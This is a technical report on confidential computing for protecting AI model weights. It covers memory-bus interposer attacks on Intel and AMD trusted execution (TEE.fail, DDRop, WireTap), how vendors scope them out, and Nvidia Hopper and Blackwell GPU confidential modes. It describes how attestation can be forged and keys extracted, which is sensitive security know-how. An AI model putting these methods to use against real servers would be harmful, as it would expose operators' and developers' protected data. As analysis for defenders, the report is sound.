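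The researchers stole the key from a fully updated machine that Intel's attestation rated "UpToDate". With it, they could certify their own attestation keys and sign any SGX or TDX report. On AMD's Zen 5, they extracted signing keys from a confidential virtual machine with ciphertext hiding enabled, because that feature does not protect against an attacker who watches the memory bus.

### Passing Nvidia's attestation without a protected GPU

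An AI developer who uses confidential GPUs checks two reports, one from the processor and one from the GPU. Chuang and colleagues tested dstack, Phala Network's software kit for running programs in TDX. They presented a forged TDX report and an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as if both came from their own machine. Two applications built on dstack, a host for programming notebooks and a front end for a language model, passed Nvidia's attestation while their workloads ran without any TEE.

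The processor's report is supposed to show that trusted software controls the GPU. If that report is false, a genuine GPU report proves only that a genuine GPU exists somewhere, so the researchers did not need to break the GPU or forge Nvidia's signature. They demonstrated the attack on dstack, and a key service that checked the reports the same way would send the key for a model's weights to an unprotected machine. The demonstration does not show how every other key service would respond.

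### DDRop makes writes disappear

Until September 2026, attacks on DDR5 could only observe memory traffic. Battering RAM's method of changing what the processor reads is impractical on DDR5, which sends commands in a different format. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes another method. An interposer corrupts a write command and blocks the error alert that the memory module would send back. The module discards the command, the processor proceeds as if the write had succeeded, and the old data stays in memory.

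The parts for DDRop cost $159 per device in a batch of ten, excluding labour. Someone has to open the server once, for a few minutes, and the rest of the attack runs in software. TEE.fail had to slow the memory to suit its second-hand equipment, which made the attack easier to notice, but DDRop works with the memory at full speed.

On TDX, the researchers attacked Intel's trusted module as it prepared a new page table. The module first fills the table with empty entries. DDRop drops those writes, so data the attacker left earlier in the same memory becomes the table. A virtual machine the attacker controls can then reach any physical address in the server. This step worked every time.

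The researchers turned it into two attacks:

- In TDX's default mode, they corrupted a victim's settings until debugging was on, with a 50% chance at each attempt. They copied the victim's memory in plain text and then restored the original settings, so its attestation looked untouched.
- In both modes, they gave a virtual machine of their own the measurement of a trusted one. The TDX module then signed a valid report for it.

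The second result is worse for someone protecting model weights. TEE.fail steals a key, which Intel could in principle revoke, but with DDRop the genuine processor signs the false report with its own key. The stronger mode does not prevent this. The effect on SEV-SNP is more limited, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

| Attack | Public since | Equipment | Access to the server | Main result |
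|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | December 2024 | About $10 | Memory module, once | Forged SEV-SNP attestation |
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | Under $50 | Interposer on DDR4 | SGX memory read and changed, false SEV-SNP attestation |
| WireTap | Autumn 2025 | Under $1,000 | Interposer on DDR4 | SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Under $1,000 | Interposer on DDR5 | SGX and TDX attestation forged, signing keys taken from SEV-SNP |
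| DDRop | September 2026 | $159 | Interposer on DDR5, installed in minutes | TDX attestation forged, victim's memory read in default mode |

All five attackers also control the server's software. In October 2025, The Hacker News reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research.

### TDXRay needs no interposer

A vendor can also declare attacks made entirely in software out of scope. TDXRay, from researchers at the University of California San Diego, CISPA and Google, lets a hostile host track which pages and which 64-byte cache lines a TDX virtual machine uses. The host can sometimes infer data from these addresses, even though the attack does not read the data itself. For example, if a program looks up each word of a customer's question in a table, the position in the table reveals the word.

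Intel's *TDXRay* (2026), an announcement from April, leaves the defence to the software inside the TEE, which should follow Intel's guidance on side channels. AMD's *TDXRay* (2026), published in May, calls the techniques known, documented and outside the threat model of SEV-SNP. AMD recommends constant-time code but still lists four series of EPYC server processors under "Affected Products". This advice is sound but limited. Developers can follow it without the operator's help, but they choose confidential virtual machines partly because existing programs run in them unchanged, and few of those programs hide their memory accesses.

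### What "out of scope" meant in practice

Intel conceded most of the technical point in its reply to WireTap and Battering RAM. It wrote that its memory encryption offers limited confidentiality, and no integrity or replay protection, against attackers with physical access, so it did not plan to give the attacks a CVE, the standard public identifier for a vulnerability. It recommended its cryptographic integrity mode, available from the fifth Xeon generation, as additional protection against aliases. A few weeks later, Intel wrote in its *TEE.fail* (2025) statement that the new attack did not change this position.

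In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), AMD announces no mitigations for Battering RAM because the attack is outside its published threat model. It gives the same answer to TEE.fail in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). SC Media reports that both companies also placed DDRop outside their threat models.

AMD has not applied the out-of-scope label consistently, though. It gave BadRAM a CVE and a fix even though its description of the attacker includes physical access. One reason may be that privileged software can rewrite the chip on some memory modules without anyone touching the server. But AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes an attack as requiring physical access and falling outside the threat model, and AMD still released firmware against it for the EPYC 7003 and 8004 on December 2, 2025, calling the update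 "defense-in-depth". Shen and Qin describe AMD's mitigations for memory attacks as selective.

The pattern fits what firmware can do. AMD could add a search for aliases at start-up because such a search is a program. Firmware cannot detect an interposer that activates only after the search is over, or add counters to an encryption circuit that has none. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that microcode could not change its memory encryption engine. A vendor that calls an attack out of scope accepts no duty to repair the flaw, and in the interposer cases no update could repair it.

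### Did the vendors narrow their promises afterwards?

Critics sometimes accuse vendors of moving an attack out of scope once they find they cannot fix it. Readers can check this against dated documents.

| Protection | Earlier document | Later document | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGX memory against physical tampering | 2016: only the processor package is trusted | March 2021: no integrity or replay protection on large servers | Promise withdrawn for new chips |
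| SEV-SNP against physical attacks | 2020: AMD's white paper | 2025: bulletins refer back to it | Limit stated from the start |
| SEV-SNP against cache side channels | 2020: the same white paper | 2026: reply to TDXRay | Limit stated from the start |
| Intel's server TEEs against physical attacks | 2021 and 2025: limits stated | 2026: "end-to-end protection" for AI workloads | Limit stated, marketing contradicts it |
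| First SEV against a hostile hypervisor | 2016: malware in the hypervisor is in the threat model | 2020: the hypervisor is "benign but vulnerable" | Threat model narrowed after attacks |

Intel did withdraw its promise of integrity and replay protection against hardware attacks. In their comparison of old and new SGX, Johnson and colleagues mark both protections "Yes" for the old version and "No" for the new one. A footnote adds that the new encryption keeps data confidential only if the attacker sees the ciphertext once, and not while the system is changing it. That fairly describes what WireTap later exploited. But Intel published this four and a half years before WireTap, and gave speed and memory as its reasons for the change. Intel knew that attacks through the memory bus were possible, because other researchers had published one in 2020 that used far more expensive equipment, but nothing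 in the 2021 paper suggests that this prompted the change.

How Intel made the change is easier to criticise. It kept the name SGX and aimed for existing programs to run unmodified on the new servers. A developer could therefore move an enclave from an old chip to a new one and lose the protection against physical tampering without changing any code.

AMD's position on SEV-SNP has been stable. Its 2025 bulletins refer to a table in its 2020 white paper, and Chuang and colleagues cite the same white paper for the point that server TEEs do not fully protect against physical attackers. *CacheWarp* (2024) cites AMD's acknowledgement, made years before TDXRay, that well-known cache attacks work against every version of SEV.

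The accusation fits the first version of SEV best, because AMD narrowed its threat model after researchers had defeated chips that no update could fix. AMD can argue that it only clarified a vague promise, but its reason for not patching the oldest chips against CacheWarp matches the newer wording.

The remaining problem is marketing that omits these limits. A security report by Intel (2026) advertises "end-to-end protection" for sensitive AI workloads, with no exception for attacks that use an interposer. Even the 2021 paper contradicts itself. Its introduction describes how server owners could tell their customers "you don't have to trust us to not reveal your data", but a few pages later it removes the protection against an owner who tampers with the memory. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, an article on TEE.fail, blames "exaggerated promises and misconceptions"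 from companies large and small.

### Who guards the server?

Vendors leave physical security to the data centre. Large cloud companies lock their buildings and control access to racks, whereas a software flaw can expose thousands of servers to an attacker on another continent. A TEE without freshness still protects against that remote attacker, other customers and an administrator who can log in but cannot enter the building. Adding freshness with a tree of counters would slow every customer's memory to stop an attack that most of them do not expect. The vendors have also published this limit, and Intel says that customers should understand how well the machines they trust are physically protected. A cloud company can help by showing, during attestation, that it holds the certificate for a particular machine.

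The researchers' objection rests on the purpose of a TEE, which is to separate who runs the chip from who secures it and who controls the data (Schneier, 2025, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*). If the operator must guard the memory, the customer has to trust the operator again. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues note that an attacker could get the few minutes of physical access they need through a rogue technician, tampering while the server is in transit, or a legal order. Shen and Qin point out that such attacks are also less demanding than the voltage glitches of earlier years. The argument that physical attacks do not scale fails for attestation, because a key stolen from one machine can sign reports on any number of others.

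Each side is right about some customers. Several blockchain networks let anyone join with a server at home. Their operators are strangers with unlimited physical access to the hardware, so the vendors' assumption is false there. An AI developer that rents from a large cloud company is safer because the company's guards keep out most thieves, but they don't protect the developer from the company itself or from a government that can compel it.

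A well-guarded data centre does not protect the developer from an attestation key stolen elsewhere. A thief could buy a server, extract its key at home and ask the developer's key service for the weights. The service can prevent this by accepting only machines on a list. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are introducing such lists, or checks that a machine is in a known cloud. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) develops the location check for confidential virtual machines. I think a developer should require one of these measures today, since neither needs a new chip, though neither helps if the thief operates a listed machine.

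### What a new chip would have to add

None of the interposer attacks needed a new chip by the test used for earlier flaws, because the attacker is outside the vendors' threat model. If the threat model includes an operator who can open the case, all of them need a new chip except BadRAM, which firmware stops.

Such a chip needs freshness as well as integrity. In a memory-protection document, Intel (2026) describes the strongest mode in its current servers, which adds a 29-bit integrity value to the encryption. A random change to a block would pass the integrity check about once in 537 million attempts. But when DDRop drops a write, the old block and its old integrity value both stay in memory and still match, so the check passes.

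The chip must also stop producing the same ciphertext for the same data, or WireTap and TEE.fail will still work. Counters can solve both problems, since the processor can mix a block's counter into both its encryption and its tag, but their overhead led Intel to drop them. A smaller tree might be practical if it covered only the page tables, the control data of virtual machines and the software that handles attestation keys. That would block the attestation forgeries described here, but leave the tenant's own keys and data open to an interposer.

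Other designs would include the memory in the trusted hardware. *YAVIN* (2026) proposes adding trusted circuits to both the processor and the memory so that they can authenticate each other's messages, but owners would have to replace their memory modules too. Building the memory into the processor package would leave no exposed bus, but *BadRAM* describes this approach as inflexible and limited in size.

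Neither Intel nor AMD announced such a chip when it replied to the 2025 attacks, and there seems to be no public plan for one. The BadRAM researchers say Intel, AMD and the chip designer Arm have "abandoned" strong memory cryptography. DDRop came 66 months after Intel stated the limit in March 2021, and it still worked on fully updated servers.

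## What changed in Nvidia's confidential computing from Hopper to Blackwell

A confidential virtual machine protects model weights only while they are on the CPU's side of the server. To reach the GPU, they have to travel over PCI Express (PCIe), which the operator can tap. On an ordinary GPU, the host can also read the memory and many of the control registers. Hopper, the generation that includes the H100 and H200, was Nvidia's first with a full confidential computing mode that protects against both. Its successor, Blackwell, has hardware to encrypt its connections to the CPU and to other GPUs, but Nvidia's software did not support all of this when the chips went on sale.

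### The processors inside a Hopper GPU

Most of the GPU's firmware is closed, so outsiders have had to piece together how the mode works. Gu and colleagues did this for the H100 by modifying the open part of Nvidia's driver and recording what it exchanged with the GPU. They identify four components that matter:

| Component | Job in confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Foundation Security Processor (FSP) | Starts early and checks the signature on the GSP's first firmware |
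| GPU System Processor (GSP) | Manages the GPU and agrees on encryption keys with the driver |
| Secure Processor (SEC2) | Checks signed commands, decrypts data sent to it and wipes memory |
| Copy engines | Move data in and out of protected memory, encrypting or decrypting it on the way |

The first three are small RISC-V computers that run their own firmware, and the copy engines are hardware blocks. Some boards also have a separate Microchip controller that checks the FSP's firmware before the FSP starts.

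It is unclear which processor signs the GPU's attestation report. Nvidia's patents describe SEC2 as the signer, but a 2023 presentation by Nvidia and Microsoft describes the FSP as the signer. The GPU's identity certificate corresponds to the boot ROM of a third processor, the GSP. A tenant has to trust all three either way, but which one signs would matter to anyone trying to repair a flaw in attestation.

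### From the virtual machine to the GPU's memory

The operator turns on confidential mode by setting a bit in a small memory chip attached to the GPU, and the setting takes effect at the next reset. During that reset, the GPU blocks access to its memory until firmware has wiped it. A firewall then hides most of the control registers from the host. Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading the H100's entire 16 MB register space, four bytes at a time. Of the roughly 4.2 million reads, 7.94% returned a non-zero value in normal mode, compared with 0.02% (1,042 reads) in confidential mode.

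Next, the driver inside the virtual machine and the GSP agree on a shared secret with a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which works even if others can read every message. They derive 44 keys from it: six for the GSP, six for SEC2 and 32 for the copy engines. Each of the eight copy engines the H100 has for this purpose uses four keys, because data moving in each direction has separate keys for the operating system's kernel and for ordinary programs.

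The virtual machine also has to check that the GPU is genuine and has acceptable firmware. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) describes how a verifier sends the GPU a random number of at least 128 bits. The GPU includes the number in its signed report, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. The verifier compares the report's 64 measurement records with reference values that Nvidia publishes separately for the driver and for the VBIOS, the GPU's start-up firmware. It also checks with an Nvidia service whether the GPU's certificate is still valid. The GPU accepts programs only after software in the virtual machine has marked it as ready.

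The developer's key service can now release the decryption key, and the virtual machine decrypts the weights in its private memory. The CPU blocks all devices from that memory, including the GPU, so the driver encrypts the weights again with a copy engine's key and puts them in the bounce buffer, a region of shared memory that both the GPU and the hypervisor can read. A copy engine fetches the ciphertext, checks that nobody has changed it, decrypts it and writes the weights to the compute protected region, which can cover about 90% of the GPU's memory.

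The circuits that run the model read the weights unencrypted from the protected memory region. Once a circuit has used that region, the hardware stops it from accessing anything outside, so even a faulty program cannot copy the weights to unprotected memory. Results leave through a copy engine, which encrypts them first.

This channel has the freshness that server memory lacks. Both ends count the messages, and each message's encryption depends on its number. If an attacker resends message 7 after the GPU has received it, the GPU tries to decrypt the copy as message 8, the authentication check fails, and the GPU rejects it. The numbering also makes identical data encrypt differently each time, so an attacker on the PCIe connection cannot build a dictionary of ciphertexts as WireTap did on the memory bus.

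Commands sent to the GPU also need protection. The driver signs the first ones, and SEC2 verifies them before setting up 16 protected channels. The driver then sends encrypted memory-management commands through those channels. SEC2 can decrypt but not encrypt, and Gu and colleagues could find no reason for this limit.

All of this still relies on the CPU. Nvidia's *Supported Platforms*, which covers a design for running confidential containers, lists AMD's EPYC 7003 series (Milan) as supported. Shen and Qin showed that a hostile operator can forge attestation reports from these CPUs.

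### Plain weights in GPU memory

Neither generation of Nvidia's large data-centre GPUs seems to encrypt its main memory. This is stacked high-bandwidth memory (HBM) inside the GPU package, so an attacker has no socket or exposed wiring where an ordinary interposer would fit. Nvidia left the memory unencrypted on the H100 for that reason, and the GPU can use it at full speed. An attacker could still open the package and probe the connections inside, but Gu and colleagues note that Nvidia considers such attacks highly impractical and excludes them from its threat model.

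The evidence for Blackwell is less direct. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes data in both generations as "transferred into the secured memory enclaves, decrypted and authenticated, and then processed". The paper also mentions keys "used to encrypt and decrypt the virtual machine and GPU memories". This phrase probably refers to the keys for data on its way to the GPU, not to encryption of the GPU's memory, because it appears almost unchanged in the 2023 paper on the H100, whose memory is not encrypted.

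One Blackwell product, the RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition, does encrypt its memory, which is in chips outside the GPU package. In its August 2025 release notes, Nvidia (2025) states that "transactions between the GPU and external video memory DRAM are encrypted", but makes no such statement about the B200, a Blackwell GPU with HBM. The notes don't explain how the RTX PRO 6000 encrypts data, so it is unclear whether the card can detect that someone has replaced a block of memory with an older copy.

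Nvidia's own hardware cannot meet all of the company's stated security goals. Nertney and Mandakolathur list protection against basic physical attacks, so that "interposers on buses such as PCIe and DDR memory cannot leak data or code". The GPU can protect its end of the PCIe connection, but DDR memory is on the CPU's side of the server. TEE.fail, an attack on DDR memory, became public two months after Nvidia published this version of the paper.

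### Direct access without the bounce buffer

The bounce buffer slows transfers because software has to encrypt the data and copy it into shared memory before the GPU can fetch it. With early H100 software, the CPU could encrypt only about 4 GB a second. At that rate, filling the 80 GB of memory on an H100 takes about 20 seconds. The weights then stay on the GPU, so this delay matters little for a model that runs for days, but the bounce buffer also slows programs that constantly exchange data with the CPU.

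Blackwell can replace the bounce buffer with two industry standards. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) defines how a confidential virtual machine checks a device and admits it to the machine's trusted area. Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) encrypts traffic on the PCIe connection in hardware. Once admitted, the GPU can read and write the virtual machine's private memory directly.

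Direct access needed new circuits in the GPU, and the CPU must support the standards too. Intel's version is called TDX Connect and AMD's is called SEV-TIO. Any PCIe switch between the two chips must also pass the encrypted traffic, and the firmware and drivers must support the new mode. Putting a Blackwell GPU into an older server is therefore not enough to get direct access.

Direct access mainly brings speed, but it also affects security. With the bounce buffer, the driver's programmers have to decide which data to encrypt, and they may miss something. Encrypting the whole connection removes most of that risk. But direct access also makes the GPU part of the virtual machine's trusted computing base. A compromised GPU can then reach the private memory that the virtual machine has opened to it, as well as the shared pages it would be limited to with a bounce buffer.

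Nvidia had not released direct access for general use by August 2025. The white paper from that month says it can be used "in the future", and every Blackwell configuration in the release notes uses a bounce buffer. A later Nvidia post, *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, does not mention TDISP and still lists the speed of encrypted transfers as a possible bottleneck. Direct access may have become available since, but none of these documents confirms it.

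### Models too large for one GPU

The limit to one GPU was a bigger problem for AI developers than the slow bounce buffer. Nvidia's speed test for that post used Qwen 3.5, a model with 397 billion parameters. At one byte each, its weights take up about 397 GB, which would nearly fill five H100s. Hopper's original confidential mode allowed only one GPU per virtual machine, so it could not have run this model.

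GPUs that share a model constantly exchange data, usually over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between them. Nvidia originally planned to protect this traffic on Hopper. Nertney's 2023 paper describes encryption engines on all paths in and out of the H100 and names NVLink among the connections an attacker might tap. *Powering the next generation of trustworthy AI in a confidential cloud* also lists hardware encryption between GPUs as part of the design Microsoft was working towards.

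Hopper's released multi-GPU mode, Protected PCIe, leaves NVLink unencrypted. Nvidia announced the mode with the words "NV Link encryption removed" and gave performance as the reason. The mode gives a single virtual machine all eight GPUs in a server and the four switches that connect them, and attestation covers both. Other customers therefore cannot use the same NVLink connections, but someone who can physically tap them can read what the GPUs send one another. When a model answers queries, this traffic is mostly intermediate results, so a tap would threaten customers' data more than the weights. The weights are also at risk if the GPUs copy them to one another.

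The speed problem arises because Hopper has no encryption circuits in its NVLink connections. Gu and colleagues expected that a GPU would have to encrypt the data, place it in an unprotected part of its memory and let the other GPU fetch and decrypt it. Blackwell has these circuits. According to a reply in the Nvidia forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, they encrypt and decrypt at close to the full speed of the connection. The CPU needs no new feature for this because the traffic does not pass through it.

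The circuits also needed software support. In August 2025, Nvidia's software still allowed only one Blackwell GPU per virtual machine, a limit described as temporary in the release notes. A participant in the forum thread had tried to start a confidential virtual machine with eight GPUs and found that NVLink did not appear. The thread ends with a report that eight B200s work with full NVLink encryption on driver version 590. Nvidia now says that B200 and B300 servers support up to eight GPUs in confidential mode with encrypted NVLink.

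By contrast, Nvidia added multi-GPU mode to Hopper chips already on sale, through driver version 570 and firmware 1.7.0. It could add this large function by update as long as it gave up the encryption that the chips' circuits could not perform quickly.

### What the protection costs in speed

In its post, Nvidia reports how much confidential mode slowed a server with B300 GPUs, an improved version of Blackwell, and an Intel CPU with TDX. Nvidia ran the Qwen model first with the mode off and then with it on, using two input lengths and between 4 and 256 simultaneous requests. Across the 14 pairs of results, turning the mode on reduced the number of tokens (pieces of text) each GPU produced per second by 1.0% to 7.5%, with an average of 3.9%.

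Only two of the 14 results reached the 98% of normal performance advertised in the post's subtitle. Losses averaged 4.9% with short inputs and 2.8% with long ones. One reason may be that the driver has to protect each piece of work it sends to the GPU. This takes about as long for a small piece as for a large one, so it slows small pieces proportionally more.

Nvidia did not run the same test on an H100, so these figures do not show how much faster Blackwell's confidential mode is than Hopper's. Nvidia also attributes part of the result to changes in SGLang and FlashInfer, two open-source programs for running language models, including one that lets the GPU continue calculating while it sends results back. Nvidia does not state how many GPUs it used, but the model is too large for one B300, so the figures presumably include the slowdown from encrypting NVLink traffic between GPUs.

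### In the chip and in the software

| Feature | What it needed | Hopper | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|---|
| One GPU per virtual machine, with a bounce buffer | New GPU circuits, firmware and a CPU with confidential virtual machines | Released | Released by August 2025 |
| Several GPUs in one virtual machine | Firmware and driver | Released, with NVLink unencrypted | Released after August 2025 |
| Encrypted NVLink | New GPU circuits, firmware and driver | Planned in 2023, missing from the released mode | Released after August 2025 |
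| Direct encrypted access to the CPU's memory | New circuits in GPU and CPU, firmware and drivers | Not available | In the chip, release not confirmed |
| Encrypted external GPU memory | Probably new GPU circuits | Not needed on the H100 | Released on the RTX PRO 6000 |

Some smaller features also arrived late or not at all. Nertney wrote in 2023 that every H100 would let several virtual machines share one GPU in confidential mode, and he listed Arm processors among the suitable CPUs. The 2025 paper covers only whole GPUs and names only Intel and AMD. In one place it also loosens the requirement for AMD chips, requiring only SEV and recommending SEV-SNP, though developers should still insist on SEV-SNP.

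Blackwell's first general release, in August 2025, could not yet replace encryption keys while the virtual machine was running, which Hopper's driver could already do in single-GPU mode. The encryption numbers each message and becomes unsafe if a number is used twice with the same key. Replacing the key before the numbers run out prevents this. The same release also lacked key replacement for Hopper in multi-GPU mode, where the program crashes if the numbers run out. Nvidia advises owners to restart the virtual machine from time to time to create new keys.

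Two servers with the same B200 GPUs could offer a buyer different protection if one has an older driver, so the developer's key service should also check the driver version in the attestation report.

### Is Blackwell Nvidia's SEV-SNP?

AMD added protection against a malicious hypervisor when it moved from SEV to SEV-SNP. Nvidia designed Hopper to protect against one from the start. Hopper authenticates data on the PCIe connection, runs only signed firmware and blocks the host from protected memory. Nvidia describes the same mechanisms for Blackwell.

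The earlier step from Ampere to Hopper is a closer parallel to flaws that needed new chips than the step from Hopper to Blackwell. On the A100, an Ampere GPU, Nvidia and Microsoft tried out a partial form of confidential computing called Ampere Protected Memory. Nvidia's engineers based it on a mechanism that keeps people from copying films while a GPU decodes them. New firmware could make existing chips keep data secret, but it could not hide the program's code or guarantee that nobody had altered the code or the data. Those protections needed new circuits in Hopper, which Nvidia's confidential computing engineers requested late in the H100's development.

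Blackwell mainly improves speed and scale. Encrypted NVLink is the one clear addition to the security guarantees, and it matters only to someone who runs a model on several GPUs and worries about physical taps on the links between them. Memory encryption on the RTX PRO 6000 protects a card whose memory chips are exposed, unlike the H100's. For a model that fits on one GPU, Nvidia's documents describe no attack by a hostile operator that would work on an H100 but fail on a B200.

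This comparison covers only what Nvidia says the two generations are designed to do. Blackwell may also fix undisclosed errors in Hopper's circuits, or contain new ones, as Intel's Ice Lake did.

### Rubin and the time between generations

Nvidia has published little about confidential computing on Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. Its product page *Confidential AI Solutions* states that the feature "is supported across the NVIDIA Rubin, NVIDIA Blackwell, and NVIDIA Hopper platforms." But the GPU table in Nvidia's *Supported Platforms* for confidential containers lists three Hopper products, three Blackwell products and none from Rubin, though the table may be out of date. Neither page explains whether Rubin encrypts its main memory or adds any guarantee that Blackwell lacks.

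Super Protocol (2026), a company that sells confidential computing services, lists three Rubin systems, including the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs. It also reports that on October 21, 2026, Nvidia announced a mode called Confidential Bare Metal for existing systems that combine Blackwell GPUs with Nvidia's Grace CPUs. In this mode, the tenant has to build and secure the host's operating system and all the other software, because no confidential virtual machine separates the tenant from the host. Since this account doesn't come from Nvidia, a buyer should wait for Nvidia's documentation before relying on it.

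Nvidia has shipped a new GPU generation roughly every two years. The first H100 systems shipped in October 2022, and Blackwell began shipping in volume in the quarter that ended in January 2025. Vera Rubin began shipping in August 2026, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's AI Empire Crushes Q2 Estimates As Data Center Demand Soars* (2026).

| Generation | First shipments | Time since the previous generation | Confidential computing generally available |
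|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | October 2022 | Not applicable | April 2024 |
| Blackwell | November 2024 to January 2025 | 25 to 27 months | By August 2025, for one GPU per virtual machine |
| Rubin | August 2026 | 19 to 21 months | Date not known |

As with Intel's and AMD's chips, these intervals do not show how long it takes to correct a particular circuit.

Nvidia's confidential computing reached customers later than the chips did. Nvidia's *Confidential Compute* page dates the early-access version for the H100 to July 2023 and the announcement of general access to April 25, 2024, about 18 months after the first systems shipped. In the early version's white paper, Nertney advised developers to use only "representative data and code", which ruled out real model weights. The wait was shorter for Blackwell, at most nine months from the start of volume shipments, but at first the protection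 covered only models that fit on one GPU.

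## Where a flaw in a GPU's trusted execution would have to be repaired

Much of the protection for model weights on an Nvidia GPU comes from software and firmware that Nvidia can replace after selling the chip. An AI developer can install some of these updates more directly than a fix for an Intel or AMD processor, without waiting for a server maker's BIOS update or for the operator. The developer installs the GPU's driver in the confidential virtual machine, and the driver comes with the firmware for the GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the GPU. Starting a virtual machine with a newer driver can therefore repair a flaw in the driver or the firmware.

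The operator still controls the VBIOS, the start-up firmware stored on the card, and can install other versions as long as Nvidia has signed them. The boot ROM, the circuits and the identity key in the fuses are below the firmware, and nobody can change them after manufacture.

### One plausible failure for each layer

Researchers have demonstrated the failures listed for the driver, the memory cells and the host CPU, though not all on the same hardware. The other failures listed are hypothetical.

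| Layer | Plausible failure | Who has to act | Repair outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | It leaves control data unencrypted in shared memory | Nvidia, then the developer | Full repair by update |
| GSP firmware | It carries out a command that the host has altered | Nvidia, then the developer | Full repair by update |
| VBIOS | It leaves a dangerous control register open to the host | Nvidia, then the operator | Full repair by update |
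| Boot ROM | It accepts firmware that Nvidia did not sign | Nvidia, in a new design | Repair only in new silicon |
| Identity key in the fuses | Any operator can read it out with software | Nvidia, in a new design | Repair only in new silicon |
| Access checks and encryption circuits | One engine can copy protected memory out unencrypted | Nvidia, if firmware can switch the engine off | Repair that removes a feature, otherwise only new silicon |
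| Memory cells | Repeated access to one row flips bits in the next | The owner, by turning on error correction | Partial repair |
| Connections inside the GPU package | Someone opens the package and probes the memory | Nobody | No repair, out of scope |
| Host CPU's TEE | The operator forges the CPU's attestation report | Intel or AMD, then the operator | Any of the five; on an EPYC 7003, only new silicon |

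A boot ROM flaw might be less serious than the table suggests, because on H100 boards with a separate controller that also checks the first firmware, forged firmware would have to pass both checks.

No update could repair a leak of the GPU's permanent identity key. New firmware does get a new attestation key, because the GPU derives that key from a fused secret and measurements of its firmware, much as AMD's chips do. But someone who had copied the identity key could still certify any attestation key they liked.

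### Six data paths into an H100

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (MLSys 2026), by Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University, extends their analysis of the H100 from the year before. They again recorded what Nvidia's open-source drivers exchanged with the GPU, and they replaced an encryption library with a modified copy to catch calls from the closed drivers. They then compared the results with Nvidia's patents. They also read the shared memory from the hypervisor, as a hostile operator could.

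Researchers found six paths by which data travels between the virtual machine and the GPU. On the path for commands to the GSP, the driver encrypts the contents of each command but not the queue data around them. That data includes a table of memory addresses, which an attacker can find because its first entry contains the table's own address. The attacker can then track commands and sometimes infer their type from how many slots they fill. The attacker can also change the pointers that mark the next command, which might make the GPU skip commands, repeat them or run them out of order.

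Gu and colleagues recorded 4,394 memory transfers between the driver and the GSP over the life of one virtual machine. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes all took about the same time, but those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer, so an operator watching the shared memory could tell large transfers from small ones without seeing their contents.

Two weaknesses concern SEC2, the processor that checks signed commands and wipes memory. Its command queue is in shared memory without encryption or a signature, so the host could direct SEC2 to different commands, although SEC2 would still reject any without a valid signature. In the 2025 version, Gu and colleagues counted this as denial of service, which confidential computing does not try to prevent. In the 2026 version, they described the same weakness but concluded that it exposes information and may partly undermine integrity.

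The host can also alter the signal that indicates SEC2 has finished wiping memory. A false signal might lead the driver to reuse memory that still holds old data. However, SEC2 can also wipe the GPU during a reset, before the host can see the GPU's memory, so a false signal alone would not give the operator the weights.

None of these experiments extracted weights or keys, and updates could probably repair most of the weaknesses. Gu and colleagues recommend encrypting the queue data as well as the commands, which would mean changing the driver and the GSP firmware. They also suggest hiding the size of transfers by making all requests take the same time or by adding random delays, which would slow some requests. Nvidia has already made one related change to the driver. Newer versions have a separate key for signing wiping commands, while earlier versions signed them with a key also used for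 other commands.

The signal from SEC2 may be harder to protect, since SEC2 can decrypt data but not encrypt it. If that limit is in the circuits, no update can make SEC2 encrypt its own signals. Nvidia might still be able to send them through a copy engine, which encrypts data.

Nvidia could use direct access to the virtual machine's private memory to move the queues out of shared memory on Blackwell, but not on Hopper. Gu and colleagues report that driver version 590 still used shared buffers on both generations. Linux gained its first support for encrypted PCIe connections in version 6.19, in February 2026.

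The researchers reported all their findings to Nvidia's product security team. Neither paper gives the date of that report, a reply from Nvidia or the date of a fix, so readers cannot tell from them how long Nvidia takes to repair its confidential mode.

### The closed path that carries the weights

Programs use Nvidia's CUDA software to send model weights to the GPU and start calculations. This path matters most to an AI developer, but Gu and colleagues could examine it least because CUDA's most important parts are closed-source. They rated the path's confidentiality and integrity as unknown. They could see which encryption keys CUDA requested but not everything it did with them, so their account of how CUDA protects weights is informed speculation.

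Other gaps in public information make it hard to predict how Nvidia would repair a flaw. Nvidia has not publicly documented most of the control registers that the host can still see. Gu and colleagues could not determine how Nvidia installs or updates SEC2's firmware. They assume that the GSP checks and loads a signed file, in which case Nvidia could update SEC2's firmware like other firmware.

Some of the findings may not apply to Blackwell. On the H100, the GSP starts SEC2, but Nvidia's driver code suggests that SEC2 can start the GSP on Blackwell. The two generations may therefore differ in the stage where a boot flaw would be hardest to repair.

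The most damaging flaws in AMD's EPYC 7003 were in the boot ROM and the fuses. On Nvidia's GPUs, both are inside the chip, so recording a driver's messages reveals little about them. The two H100 papers report no boot ROM flaw, but this is weak evidence that the ROM is sound.

### Rowhammer on graphics cards

Memory chips store each bit as an electrical charge in a cell, and the cells form rows. If a program opens one row many times in quick succession, charge can leak from the neighbouring rows and flip some of their bits. Researchers have known of this effect, called Rowhammer, in CPU memory for over a decade. Newer memory chips detect heavily used rows and refresh their neighbours early. Attackers get around this by also opening decoy rows, so that the chip tracks those instead of the rows causing the flips.

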